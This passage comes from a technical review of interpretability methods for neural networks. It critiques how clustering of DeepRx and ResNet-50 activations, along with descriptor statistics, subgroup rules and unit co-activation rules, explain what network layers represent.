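Very different feature maps can have the same average. For example, a unit that responds weakly everywhere and one that responds strongly in a few places may both average 0.1. Tuononen and colleagues refined the method in 2025 to try to preserve this difference, and applied the refined version to DeepRx and the image classifier ResNet-50.

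They begin with the scale. For each unit *u*, they calculate the mean μᵤ and the standard deviation σᵤ of its activations over all inputs and positions. Each activation *a* then becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the mean:

z = (a − μᵤ) / σᵤ

In the table above, unit A has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.40, so input 1 has a z-score of 0.87. Unit B has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 4.03, so input 1 has a z-score of −0.87. Z-scoring moves each unit's zero, which Bäuerle and colleagues wanted to avoid. That matters little here, because the shift is the same for every input and so doesn't change the Euclidean distances between them.

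The second step describes how a unit's values are distributed over the feature map of one input. A kernel density estimate does this by placing a small bell curve on every value and averaging the curves, which produces a smooth version of a histogram:

f(x) = (1 / QH) Σ K((x − z_q) / H)

Here *Q* is the number of positions in the feature map, *z_q* is the z-score at position *q*, *K* is the bell curve and *H* sets its width. Tuononen and colleagues set *H* by a standard rule, H = Q^(−1/5), which gives about 0.21 for the 2,688 positions in a DeepRx feature map. They read the height of the resulting curve at ten evenly spaced points between −2.576 and 2.576, a range that holds 99% of a normal distribution. This describes B1-PRE with 640 numbers per input instead of 64.

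Activations do not follow a normal distribution, though. The layers studied in the paper replace every negative value with zero, so the data typically contain many zeros. In the master's thesis that preceded the paper, Vu also found the data skewed and suggested a logarithm or a power transformation instead of z-scores.

The third change is the distance. If *p* and *q* are the lists of numbers for two inputs, their Jensen-Shannon distance is

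D = √( ½ Σₖ [ pₖ ln(2pₖ / (pₖ + qₖ)) + qₖ ln(2qₖ / (pₖ + qₖ)) ] )

The distance is zero when the lists are identical. For probability distributions, its maximum is √(ln 2), about 0.83, which it reaches when the two distributions do not overlap. Tuononen and colleagues chose this distance partly because it has an upper limit.

The limit holds only if each list sums to 1, but heights read off a density curve generally don't sum to 1. If a curve lies entirely within the range, its ten heights sum to about 1.75, so the 640 numbers sum to about 112 and the distance can reach 8.8. Dividing each list by its sum would restore the limit, but the published formula doesn't do this. If all the lists had the same sum, this omission would multiply every distance by the same factor and leave the groups unchanged. But when an input has many extreme activations, part of its curve lies outside the range, so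 its list has a smaller sum. The distance between two inputs may therefore partly reflect how much of each curve lies outside the range.

The new distance distinguishes the shapes of nearby distributions well but gives little indication of how far apart distant ones are. Suppose one feature map has the z-score 0 everywhere and another has 1 everywhere. With such narrow bell curves, the two densities hardly overlap, so the distance is already close to its maximum. Raising the second map's z-scores to 2 barely changes it, whereas the distance between the maps' averages would double.

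### Almost all inputs left out, or almost all in one group

Tuononen and colleagues first ran the original method with the settings Bäuerle and colleagues recommend (the leaf rule and a minimum cluster size of five). It left 73–95% of the images unclustered on two layers of ResNet-50, and 59–97% of the inputs unclustered on three layers of DeepRx. In every DeepRx layer, the unclustered share rose as they added inputs. The refinement didn't help, leaving 97.9% of 40,000 inputs unclustered in B1-PRE, compared with 97.4% for the original method.

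The original method had put the remaining 1,053 inputs into 101 groups of about ten each. Groups this small may have arisen by chance. Forty thousand points scattered at random would also contain some places where ten lie close together, and the leaf rule picks out such places.

These figures seem to conflict with the report by Bäuerle and colleagues that the default settings worked well for all their networks, but the two teams judged success differently. Bäuerle and colleagues found that people could name the groups the method returned, but did not report how many images belonged to no group. A developer can learn something about a classifier's layer from fifty recognisable groups, even if they cover only a tenth of the images. With radio inputs, people can't recognise what a group has in common by looking at it, so the developer has to rely on statistics about the group, and ten inputs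 are too few to make those reliable.

The studies also differ in smaller ways. Tuononen and colleagues wrote their own version of the software because they could not find a public copy of the original, and their ResNet-50 used weights from a different source. Such differences may partly explain the high share of unclustered images, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, since the share was high in both layers and at every sample size.

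They then switched to the excess of mass rule, which leaves fewer inputs out. The table shows the result for B1-PRE with 40,000 inputs.

| Minimum size | Original method: unclustered | Original method: groups | Refined method: unclustered | Refined method: groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 721 | 7 | 316 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,614 | 3 | 6,885 | 8 |
| 9 | 8,659 | 2 | 24,623 | 6 |
| 11 | 8,935 | 2 | 18,543 | 2 |
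| 13 | 37,495 | 6 | 18,595 | 2 |
| 19 | 37,334 | 5 | 19,182 | 2 |

Tuononen and colleagues describe the refined method as more stable because it avoids jumps like the original method's between sizes 11 and 13. This is true at larger sizes, but at smaller sizes the refined method also climbs steeply, and from sizes 5 to 11 it leaves out at least twice as many inputs as the original.

When few inputs are left ungrouped, almost all inputs fall into one group. With a minimum group size of five, the original method put 38,373 inputs in one group and 13 in the other two. The refined method put 33,063 in one group and 52 in the other seven. HDBSCAN software normally does not return the whole data set as a single group, so data without divisions tends to come out as one very large group and a few tiny ones.

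The large group has no property that distinguishes it from the data set as a whole. In the refined version, its SNR averages 7.45 dB with a standard deviation of 10.11. The simulator spread SNR values evenly between −10 and 25 dB, which gives an average of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 10.10. Delay spread and user speed also cover their full ranges, and the two types of simulated radio channel each make up half of the group.

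Two measures of quality confirm that the groups are weak. The largest group had a persistence score of 0.12 with the original method and 0.07 with the refined one, and most of the small groups scored 0.00 or 0.01. The second measure, density-based clustering validation (DBCV), runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are dense inside and separated by sparse regions. It was close to zero for both methods, at 0.06 for the original and 0.01 for the refined one. These scores cannot show which method is better, because the methods measure distance differently.

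The last block of the network gave a different result, which the paper's summary omits. In its OUT-POST layer, the excess of mass rule with a minimum size of five did not produce one giant group. With the refined method, it formed 139 groups from 18,580 of the 40,000 inputs. Tuononen and colleagues found these easier to interpret, with groups at the low and high ends of the SNR range. Just before its output, the network may respond to very noisy and very clean signals in a few typical ways, with no clear boundaries in between. Or the groups may simply be where inputs bunch up at the two ends of a continuous range.

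Vu was more optimistic in the earlier thesis, reporting that the modified method extracts more patterns, and more stable ones, but requires much more computation. The thesis also reports that SNR characterises the most prominent concepts, while user speed does not. The 2025 paper keeps the conclusion about SNR but no longer claims to have found distinct concepts.

### Why reducing the dimensions did not help

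Clustering becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows, because distances become more alike and no region stands out as dense. Without any summary or scaling, HDBSCAN left all 40,000 inputs unclustered in OUT-POST. A run on the raw activations of B1-PRE had not finished after 341 hours.

A common remedy is to compress the activations before clustering them. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) does this by first linking each input to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, with stronger links to closer ones. It then places the inputs in a space with fewer dimensions and moves them until linked inputs are close together and others are apart.

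Tuononen and colleagues compressed the activations to 5, 10 and 15 dimensions and then ran HDBSCAN. The results changed abruptly with the settings, even though the receiver stayed the same. With the refined method on B1-PRE and 15 dimensions, a minimum group size of 17 gave 148 groups and left 21,773 inputs unclustered, while a minimum of 19 gave two groups and left no inputs unclustered. With 10 dimensions and a minimum of 19, there were 90 groups and 13,387 unclustered inputs.

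In OUT-POST, compression to five dimensions raised the number of groups from 139 to 1,176 and the number of grouped inputs from about 19,000 to 24,000. But the new groups had no clear physical interpretation, whereas some of the original 139 did. The researchers suspect that UMAP splits continuous regions, a known fault of the algorithm, and that HDBSCAN then identifies the pieces as separate groups.

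The two algorithms are also an awkward combination because UMAP shrinks the differences in density that HDBSCAN uses to find groups. UMAP does this by assuming that the inputs are spread evenly over the surface on which they lie and measuring closeness relative to each input's own neighbourhood. A sparse region between two groups may disappear as a result, and where UMAP tears the surface, it creates gaps that were not there before.

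### A continuum ordered by SNR

Tuononen and colleagues also used UMAP to plot the activations in two dimensions, for visualization only. They saw a continuous band rather than separate clumps. When they coloured each input by its SNR, the colour changed gradually from one end of the band to the other. With the refined method, the band had two branches that met at low SNR. They conclude that SNR is the main factor in how DeepRx arranges its inputs.

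This method is close to what Bäuerle and colleagues wanted to avoid. They objected that two-dimensional maps lose a lot of information and leave the viewer to cluster the inputs by eye. The objection is weaker here because the researchers coloured the map by a known descriptor, so they did not have to guess what the inputs shared.

UMAP's faults also make some features of the map less reliable than others. A gap is poor evidence of a real division, since UMAP can tear a continuous region apart. The length of the band and the distances between its parts mean little, because UMAP preserves neighbourhoods rather than distances. The gradual change of colour is better evidence, because many inputs with similar SNR must have been neighbours in the original activations to end up side by side all along the band.

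Tuononen and colleagues found the pattern with the original method, the refined method and raw activations, and in the layers B3-POST and OUT-POST as well as B1-PRE. It is also consistent with the probe results, since the probes could predict the SNR from DeepRx's activations but not the delay spread or the user speed. Conventional receivers adapt to the SNR gradually, without switching between fixed modes, so engineers would expect a good receiver to produce a continuum.

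Another possible explanation comes from Honkala and colleagues, who designed DeepRx. They think the network is accurate because it uses the fact that data symbols can take only certain known values. At high SNR, the received values cluster tightly around these known values, and at low SNR the clusters blur together. A unit that responds to how tightly the values cluster would change its activity smoothly with the SNR. Nobody has shown that B1-PRE contains such units.

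The evidence that the layer groups inputs by SNR is so far only visual, from a coloured map. A numerical test would compare each input's SNR with that of its nearest neighbours in the activations. Two inputs drawn at random from this data set differ by 11.7 dB on average, a third of the 35 dB range, so a difference of only 1 or 2 dB between neighbours would support the SNR reading without relying on the map. The same calculation for delay spread and speed would show whether they have a smaller influence that is hard to see on the map. For random pairs, the average difference in delay spread is about 97 nanoseconds.

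Even then, a developer would have to repeat the calculation on the raw inputs, as with probes, before concluding that the network had learned to arrange signals by SNR. The check is needed because noisy and clean signals may already lie in different regions before they enter the network.

Tuononen and colleagues note that the type of simulated radio channel accounts for some variation at high SNR, but they do not say what separates the two branches. The branches may reflect whether the pilots occupy one time step or two. That two-way difference could split a band, and extra pilots might help less when noise dominates. Tuononen and colleagues do not report a map coloured by the number of pilots.

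The map of B3-POST made from raw activations may also reflect user speed, since slower users tended to lie near the centre and faster ones further out. The researchers treat this pattern with caution because they judged it by eye and there were many exceptions. But an effect of speed would be most likely to appear in raw activations, because they keep the order of values in time, which both the mean and the density estimate remove.

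### When to look for groups and when for a continuum

HDBSCAN finds dense groups of points separated by sparse gaps. These gaps can come from the layer or from the choice of inputs. The simulator drew SNR values evenly from the whole range, so the inputs had no gap in SNR, and a layer that responds smoothly to SNR could not create one. If the simulator had produced only signals at 0 dB and 20 dB, the same layer would probably have produced two clear groups. They would have looked like two concepts, and the clustering would not have shown that the layer responds to every value in between.

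Photographs in ImageNet, by contrast, come in a thousand categories, and few show something halfway between a fish and a van. The last layers of a classifier also learn to separate those categories, so it makes sense to look for groups there. Bäuerle and colleagues found fewer groups in early layers, and those groups were harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that early layers respond to simple features like colours and line segments, which pictures combine in so many ways that few share the same combination. A layer of a radio receiver may resemble these early layers more than the late ones.

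The lack of groups in DeepRx is therefore evidence mainly about properties that come in categories. The clustered inputs used two types of radio channel, one with a direct line of sight to the transmitter and one without, and the large groups in B1-PRE mixed them equally. This suggests that the layer does not separate the two, at least not strongly enough for HDBSCAN to detect. Inputs might also group by modulation scheme, and Honkala and colleagues trained the original DeepRx on several schemes, but the clustered inputs all used the same one.

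When the inputs form a continuum, a developer can describe how the activations change along it instead of forming groups. One way is to divide the inputs into narrow SNR bands and record each unit's average activation in each band. This reuses Krug's profiles, with a better reason for choosing the descriptor. The averages would distinguish a unit whose activation rises steadily with SNR from one that switches on at 10 dB. Another way is to find the nearest neighbours of any input of interest and compare their descriptors with those of the background set, as one would for a group. Tuononen and colleagues propose using such neighbours to recognise unfamiliar signals while a receiver is running. Comparing neighbours requires no boundary between groups and also covers the inputs that HDBSCAN leaves out.

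## Describing a group of inputs

Clustering gives a developer a list of the inputs in each group. If the inputs have no intuitive meaning, the developer has to look up their descriptors and work out which descriptors set each group apart.

Tuononen and colleagues include the following summary of a group of DeepRx inputs in a diagram of their method.

| Descriptor | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
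| SNR | 7.5 dB | 10.1 dB |
| User speed | 17.2 m/s | 10.0 m/s |
| Delay spread | 155 ns | 84 ns |

These numbers, like those for the giant group in layer B1-PRE, only reflect the simulator's settings. Delay spreads spaced evenly from 10 to 300 nanoseconds, for example, have a mean of 155 and a standard deviation of (300 − 10)/√12 = 84. A random sample of the inputs would produce the same summary, but an engineer could easily mistake it for a description of fairly clean signals from people driving through a town at about 62 km/h.

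### Comparing the group with the background set

A group's average becomes informative only next to the average of the background set. The standardised difference puts the two together:

d = (group mean − background mean) / background standard deviation

Suppose a group has a mean SNR of 2 dB, and the background set has a mean of 10 dB and a standard deviation of 8 dB. The standardised difference is then d = (2 − 10)/8 = −1.0, so the group's mean is one standard deviation below the background mean. The units cancel, so a developer can rank differences measured in decibels, nanoseconds and metres per second on one scale. For the giant DeepRx group, the standardised differences in SNR and delay spread are both smaller than 0.01.

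A group that large cannot differ much from the background, because it makes up most of the background. Even if the 17% of inputs outside it were the noisiest, the group's mean SNR would rise only to 10.5 dB, and *d* would be 0.30. For large groups it is better to compare the inputs inside with those outside. In this hypothetical case, their means would be 17.5 dB apart, or 1.7 standard deviations.

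Small groups have the opposite problem. One tiny group in the same layer has five inputs with an average delay spread of 222 nanoseconds, which gives a *d* of 0.8. But the average of five randomly drawn inputs typically differs from the background average by 37 nanoseconds, and this group's average differs by 67. With seven tiny groups and several descriptors to compare, a few differences this large should occur by chance.

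Another tiny group, from the original clustering method, seems more striking, but its published figures contradict each other. The counts assign all seven of its inputs to the radio channel without a line of sight, while the same listing gives the group an average of 0.43 on a scale where 0 stands for one channel type and 1 for the other. If all seven inputs were of the same type, the average would be 0 or 1.

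The standardised difference also misses groups that are unusual only in being narrow. If every input in a DeepRx group had an SNR between 6 and 9 dB, the mean would be close to 7.5 dB and *d* close to zero, even though SNR would describe the group almost perfectly. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) uses a measure that detects this, the reduction in variance:

reduction = 1 − (variance in the group / variance in the background set)

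For the narrow group, the reduction is about 0.99. For the giant group it is zero.

The result depends on which inputs the developer compares the group with. That paper groups the images that a network got wrong and compares each group with all the other errors. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) compares its groups with random images from the simulator instead. In a radio receiver, most errors occur at low SNR, so almost any group of errors has a low SNR compared with all inputs. Compared with other errors, the same group might stand out for its long delay spread, which is more useful to someone who already knows that noise causes errors.

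### Hundreds of descriptors

When software computes descriptors from the raw values, a developer may have hundreds to choose from. In *NetBurst*, Guthula, Wu and colleagues (2025) worked with recordings of internet traffic. A network operator can't tell from a series of byte counts whether a spike is an attack or routine. They trained a neural network to summarise each series, clustered the summaries, and computed about 770 statistics per series as possible descriptors, such as burstiness and periodicity.

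The method picks statistics for a group's description by multiplying two scores. The first is the size of the standardised difference, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second, centred kernel alignment, measures whether inputs that are close together in the network's representation also have similar values of the statistic. It is meant to exclude statistics that happen to differ between groups but that the network does not represent. A statistic with a rescaled difference of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.8 scores 0.4. The group's interpretability score is the sum of its few highest scores.

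The idea is sound, but Guthula and colleagues calculate the alignment within each group, which can penalise the best descriptions. If all inputs in a group have the same SNR, SNR can't explain why some of them are closer together than others, so its alignment and the product are both zero. They also add up the best scores, so several statistics that measure nearly the same thing can all raise the total. The median score of their groups was 16 times higher than that of the strongest competitor's, but the score only measures how well statistics fit a group, so it doesn't show whether an operator understands the result.

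### Searching for rules

A ranking of descriptors does not show how they combine. Connor, Jurek-Loughrey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Importance*, tested this with 120 synthetic data sets containing planted patterns. In some, two features were both high. In others, two features were high for about half of the inputs and low for the rest. They trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to recognise each pattern, then shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much the predictions worsened. On average, 88% to 100% of the planted features ranked at the top, depending on the pattern. But the ranking looks the same whether the features were both high or were high for some inputs and low for others.

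In practice, many groups need a combination of parameters to describe them. In the study that compared groups of errors with random simulator images, 20 of the 26 groups had more than one simulator parameter with a much smaller variance than in the random images.

Subgroup discovery searches for such combinations and states them as rules. *Subgroup Discovery in Unstructured Data* (Arab, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule as a set of conditions joined by "and", each of which restricts one attribute to a value or an interval. For a group of radio inputs, a rule might be "SNR below 0 dB and delay spread above 200 nanoseconds". The search also needs a target, here membership of the group.

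Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inputs belong to a group, and that a rule covers 120 inputs, 84 of them in the group.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all inputs that satisfy the rule | 120/1,000 = 0.12 |
| Precision | Share of the covered inputs that belong to the group | 84/120 = 0.70 |
| Recall | Share of the group that the rule covers | 84/100 = 0.84 |
| Weighted relative accuracy | Coverage × (precision − the group's share of all inputs) | 0.12 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.072 |

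Weighted relative accuracy is the number of group members a rule covers beyond what would be expected by chance, divided by the total number of inputs. This rule covers 120 inputs, 84 of which are in the group. A random selection of 120 inputs would include 12 members on average, so the rule covers 72 more, or 0.072 of all inputs. A perfect rule for this group would score 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09.

A rule can have high precision and recall without distinguishing a group from other inputs. The giant DeepRx group contains 83% of the inputs, so the rule "any input" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.83 for that group, but a weighted relative accuracy of zero.

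Developers may prefer a narrower rule with fewer false matches. Suppose another rule covers only 40 inputs, 38 of them in the group. Its precision is 0.95, but its recall is 0.38 and its weighted relative accuracy is 0.034. Arab and colleagues give a general formula in which coverage is raised to a power α:

Q = coverage^α × (precision − the group's share of all inputs)

Setting α to 1 gives weighted relative accuracy, and setting it to 0 ignores coverage. In this example, the narrow rule scores best only if α is below about 0.32. A high α therefore suits a developer who wants to know what most of the group has in common.

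With few descriptors, a program can try every rule. Four descriptors with five intervals each allow 1,295 rules. Fifty such descriptors allow 2.45 million rules with exactly three conditions, so programs often use a shortcut called beam search. It starts with the empty rule, which covers everything. It then adds one condition at a time and keeps only the best few rules at each step. Beam search can miss a combination whose parts look useless on their own. If a group contained noisy signals with long delays and clean signals with short ones, "SNR below 0 dB" and "delay above 200 nanoseconds" might each fail to improve on the empty rule, and the search could drop both before trying them together.

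This example also needs two rules, one for the noisy signals and one for the clean ones. *Embedding-based Silhouette Community Detection* (2019) contrasts subgroup discovery, which looks for individual readable rules, with classification, which tries to build a complete model. A rule with a recall of 0.5 may therefore describe half the group well.

The conditions have to use readable descriptors. Arab and colleagues point out that rules about single pixels describe too little of an image, and the same is true of single radio samples. They instead train a network that compresses each image into a few learned variables, and search for rules over those. But these variables have no names, so a viewer still has to look at images to see what they mean. With DeepRx, such a rule would only replace one unreadable number with another. Developers can also search for rules over a network's units, as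 *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (2024) does for networks that process graphs. The next section covers that approach with other pattern explanations.

### Tracing membership back to the features

Subgroup discovery finds rules that fit a group, without considering how the clustering algorithm formed it. In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) instead explain why the algorithm assigns an input to a cluster. They rewrite the clustering as a small neural network that makes the same assignments, so methods for explaining networks also work on it.

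Their method applies to k-means, which represents each group by its average, or centroid, and assigns an input to the nearest one. If μ_c is the centroid of the input's group and μ_k the centroid of a rival group, the evidence for the group over its rival is the difference between the squared distances:

h_k = ‖x − μ_k‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖² = 2(μ_c − μ_k) · x + ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

The squares of *x* cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the input's values plus a constant, which is what a unit in an ordinary network layer computes. A second layer takes a smoothed minimum over all the rivals, because an input belongs to a group only if the group beats its closest rival.

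In a layer with two units, for example, group A might have its centroid at (2, 0) and group B at (0, 1). An input with activations (2, 1) has a squared distance of 1 from A and 4 from B, so the evidence for A is 4 − 1 = 3. In the weighted sum, the first unit contributes 2 × (2 − 0) × 2 = 8, the second contributes 2 × (0 − 1) × 1 = −2, and the constant is −3. The first unit therefore puts the input in A, even though the second counts in favour of B.

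When the clustering uses a layer's activations, the network's earlier layers go in front of this small one. Layer-wise relevance propagation, introduced with the frequency methods, can then trace the evidence for a group back through the units to the input. Kauffmann and colleagues did this with VGG-16, an image classifier. They clustered the activations at each position of an image into eight groups and highlighted the pixels responsible. In a middle layer, the groups corresponded to edges at particular angles and to colours, which became less prominent in a later layer.

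They also clustered messages from 20 mailing lists. The groups matched the lists poorly, with a purity of only 45%, which would normally suggest bad clustering. But the relevance scores suggested that the clustering was better than that. In two messages from different lists, the word "evidence" was relevant to their shared group, along with related words such as "court" and "warrant".

The input to this clustering was a list of 50 abstract numbers per message rather than words, and Kauffmann and colleagues note that relevance scores for those numbers would be hard to interpret. But each message's numbers came from an average of word vectors, so the researchers could divide the relevance among the words.

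Radio samples have no intuitive meaning. DeepRx takes 26,880 input numbers, and listing those with the highest relevance scores would explain little. But the numbers' positions on the grid do have a meaning. A developer could add up the relevance of the pilot positions and compare it with that of the data positions, or compare one time step with another. This might show that a group depends mostly on the pilots, although it wouldn't show what about the pilots matters. Nobody appears to have tried this on DeepRx.

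A more basic obstacle is that Kauffmann and colleagues left DBSCAN and hierarchical clustering for future work, and the DeepRx groups come from HDBSCAN, which combines the two. A developer could build a k-means model around the groups HDBSCAN found, much as Kauffmann and colleagues did with the ten handwritten digits. The explanation would then apply to the k-means model, which is reliable only where it assigns inputs to the same groups as HDBSCAN. The k-means model would also have to assign a group to every input that HDBSCAN left unclustered.

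### Ambiguous, overlong and missing descriptions

Descriptors are often correlated. In recordings from a real network, distant users might have both a low SNR and a long delay spread, so a rule about either would cover nearly the same inputs. *Enhancing Clustering* (2026) removes such redundancy by keeping only one rule for each distinct set of covered inputs. This shortens the list, but the developer then sees only one of the two explanations that the data support. Showing both rules as alternatives would be safer.

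To separate the effects of SNR and delay spread, a developer can compare the group with background inputs that have similar SNRs. Suppose the group's mean delay spread is 230 nanoseconds, against 155 for the whole background set. If other inputs with equally low SNRs average 225, only 5 of the 75 nanoseconds remain unexplained, and the delay spread adds almost nothing to the description. The developer should also compare SNRs among inputs with similar delay spreads. If neither descriptor adds anything once the other is fixed, the developer cannot tell from the recordings which one characterizes the group, but can find out with simulated inputs by varying the two independently.

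DeepRx's simulator draws SNR, delay spread and Doppler shift independently, but Tuononen and colleagues also list each group's bit error rate, which is bound to depend on SNR. Among the seven tiny groups from the refined method, the group with the lowest average SNR has the highest error rate (8.4%), and the group with the highest average SNR has the lowest error rate (3.5%). The error rate is worth reporting as a consequence of belonging to a group, but it doesn't explain well why the layer put those inputs together.

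Rules can also become too long. Each added condition makes a rule cover fewer inputs, until the few that remain all belong to the group. Suppose a group contains a tenth of the inputs, and a program tries the 2.45 million three-condition rules mentioned above. If each rule covered five inputs at random, about 25 rules would reach a precision of 1 by chance. Limiting the number of conditions helps, and a later section covers correcting for so many comparisons. *Explaining Anomalies in Groups with Characterizing Subspace Rules* (2017) instead chooses rules that minimise the description length, so an extra condition is worth adding only if it shortens the list of exceptions by more than it lengthens the rule.

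A long description may also mean that the right descriptor is missing. Suppose a layer responds to how accurately the radio channel can be estimated from the pilots. Averaging two equally noisy pilots halves the noise power, a 3 dB gain, so the search might return "SNR above 10 dB with one pilot step, or above 7 dB with two". A developer who recognises why the thresholds differ by 3 dB could add the accuracy of the channel estimate as a descriptor and replace both rules with one condition.

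*LangLasso* (2026) uses a language model to turn the statistics into a sentence. For one group, the model wrote of "many high-income couples without children", which was correct but left out the size of the income gap. A table of statistics would have included it. The model also grouped calcium and sodium together as minerals, which is helpful but depends on the columns having names. For radio data, the sentence should at least keep the numbers.

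Some groups of inputs cannot be described in the available terms. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) gives an example from simulated faces, where a shadow may change how the shape of a nose appears to the network. No single simulator setting controls the shadow, because it depends on the direction and strength of the light and the position of the head.

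A developer can check whether more searching is worthwhile by training a flexible model, such as a random forest, to predict group membership from all the descriptors at once. If the model succeeds on new inputs, the descriptors contain the necessary information, and the developer needs better rules or a better descriptor. If it fails, either the list lacks the relevant quantity or the group is an accident of the sample. Clustering a fresh set of inputs helps to distinguish these two cases, since an accidental group is unlikely to reappear. If the group reappears but still has no description, the developer should report it as unexplained, with its size and some example inputs, so that a later descriptor can be tried on it.

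### Describing a continuum

All these measures take the group as given, so a good score does not prove that the group is real. Suppose a developer cuts DeepRx's SNR range into three equal parts and calls them noisy, medium and clean. The noisy part averages −4.2 dB, which gives a standardised difference of −1.2, and the rule "SNR below 1.7 dB" has perfect precision and recall. The clean part scores just as well. But the developer invented the boundaries, and the layer may respond almost identically to signals at 1.6 and 1.8 dB.

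Tuononen and colleagues found a continuous band of activations ordered by SNR. It is better to describe such a band by how each descriptor changes along it. This requires a position for every input that does not depend on the descriptors, since otherwise the reasoning would be circular. A developer can link each input to its nearest neighbours in the full activations, choose a starting input at one end of the band, and define each input's position as the length of the shortest route to it through the links. Distances on a UMAP plot are unsuitable because UMAP distorts them.

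The developer then divides the band into short stretches and, for each one, records the median and the middle half of each descriptor's values. The stretches only summarise the trend, and moving their edges should barely change it. The table gives invented results for three stretches.

| Part of the band | SNR: median | SNR: middle half | Delay spread: median | Delay spread: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
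| First tenth | −8 dB | −9 to −6 dB | 154 ns | 82 to 228 ns |
| Around the middle | 7 dB | 5 to 10 dB | 156 ns | 83 to 227 ns |
| Last tenth | 23 dB | 21 to 24 dB | 155 ns | 82 to 227 ns |

Here the SNR rises by 31 dB along the band but varies by only a few decibels within each stretch, so position on the band approximately measures SNR. The delay spread has the same median and range in every stretch as in the background set, so it is unrelated to the ordering. A rank correlation summarizes the trend in one number, which is 1 if the descriptor always rises along the band and near 0 if it shows no consistent direction. It would miss a descriptor that rises and then falls, so the developer should look at the medians too.

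A descriptor can also influence the activations without changing an input's position along the band. In the maps of B1-PRE, Tuononen and colleagues noticed that some inputs with long delay spreads lay slightly off the main path. A developer could measure how far each input lies from the average activations of inputs with similar SNRs, and check whether that distance grows with the delay spread. Where the band splits into branches, as it did with the refined method, the developer can treat each branch as a group and compare the groups in the usual way, using inputs with similar SNRs.

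The same data can show whether a boundary is justified. The developer can average the activations in steps of 1 dB and measure the distance from each average to the next. If the layer responds smoothly, these distances will change only gradually. A sudden large distance between 9 and 10 dB would mean that the layer responds differently to signals on either side, and "below 9 dB" and "above 10 dB" would then be reasonable groups.

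## Finding and describing units that act together

Clustering compares inputs by a layer's whole response. If two inputs produce the same activations in five of the 64 units of DeepRx's layer B1-PRE and very different ones in the rest, HDBSCAN will probably not group them. A developer interested in those five units has to look instead for sets of units that tend to be active together, and then find out when this happens. One input can activate many such sets, whereas HDBSCAN assigns it to at most one group.

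### From activations to on/off items

Many of the search methods come from shopping-basket analysis, where a product is either present or absent. To use them, a developer must turn each activation into "on" or "off". Many layers, including those studied in DeepRx, replace negative values with zero, so the obvious choice is to count every positive value as on. The table applies this rule to three invented inputs.

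| Input | SNR | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Units that are on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 dB | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | B, C |
| 2 | 5 dB | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | A, C |
| 3 | 20 dB | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 | A, C |

Inputs 2 and 3 now look identical, although unit C responds much more strongly to the cleaner signal. In *What's in the Box?*, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) use this threshold because it gives them rules that people can read directly, but they acknowledge that it may discard information about response strength that later layers use.

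The loss could be serious for DeepRx because its activations seem to change gradually with SNR. A unit whose output rose steadily from just above zero at −10 dB would be on for every input, so no rule about it could be informative. A developer can give such a unit several items, such as "above 0" and "above 1", but then has to choose the cut-offs and search more combinations.

The developer must also decide how to handle convolutional layers, where each unit outputs many values per input. Each unit in B1-PRE outputs 2,688 values, and at least one will almost always be positive. The developer can apply a higher threshold to the unit's average output or treat every position as a separate item.

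### A rule between two units

Suppose that among 1,000 inputs, unit A is on for 200, unit B for 250, and both for 150. The rule "if A is on, B is on" has a confidence of 150/200 = 0.75. This confidence means little without B's overall rate, since a unit that is on for 75% of all inputs would reach the same confidence by chance. If A and B were independent, they would be on together for 200 × 250/1,000 = 50 inputs. The lift is the ratio of the actual overlap to this expected overlap, which here is 150/50 = 3.

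The reverse rule, "if B is on, A is on", has a confidence of 150/250 = 0.60 and the same lift. The direction of a rule therefore doesn't show that one unit influences the other. Units in the same layer of an ordinary feedforward network can't influence each other.

The overlap may only reflect a condition to which both units respond. Suppose both switch on only for the noisiest third of the inputs, A for 60% of them and B for 75%, independently of each other. This would give the same counts of 200, 250 and 150. A developer can check for this by calculating the lift separately for inputs with similar SNRs. In this example, the lift would fall to 1 within the noisy third.

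A large overlap may also have no recognisable meaning. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines units of sparse autoencoders on text. These autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features. The paper covers 120 pairs of units that were active together at least five or ten times as often as chance predicts, in both training and test data. Six pairs had no describable pattern in the text that activated both units, even when the overlap was 18 times the chance level. Text is readable, so the data can't explain the lack of a description in those cases.

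### Choosing the rules that compress the activations

Two 64-unit layers have 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible rules linking a set of units in one layer to a set in the other. Even a search limited to rules with high confidence or lift can return millions, many of them variations on one another. Fischer and colleagues' algorithm, ExplaiNN, instead looks for the set of rules that describes all the on/off values in the fewest bits.

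In the example above, recording which 250 of the 1,000 inputs switch on unit B takes about 806 bits without a rule. This is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 250 inputs from 1,000. With the rule "if A is on, B is on", and with A's inputs already recorded, it takes 158 bits to specify which 150 of A's 200 inputs also switch on B, and another 464 bits to specify B's remaining 100 inputs. This shortens the description by about 180 bits, while stating the rule takes only around 20 bits in a layer of 64 units.

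If the overlap had been 50 inputs, as expected by chance, the rule would have made the description about 70 bits longer and the algorithm would have rejected it. The algorithm would also reject a near copy of an existing rule, because the existing rule would already have saved most of the bits that the copy could save.

Real activations are noisy, so ExplaiNN allows a rule to apply when only some of its units are on, for example any four out of five. The minimum can be as low as one, which rules about several class labels need because a classifier assigns only one label to each picture.

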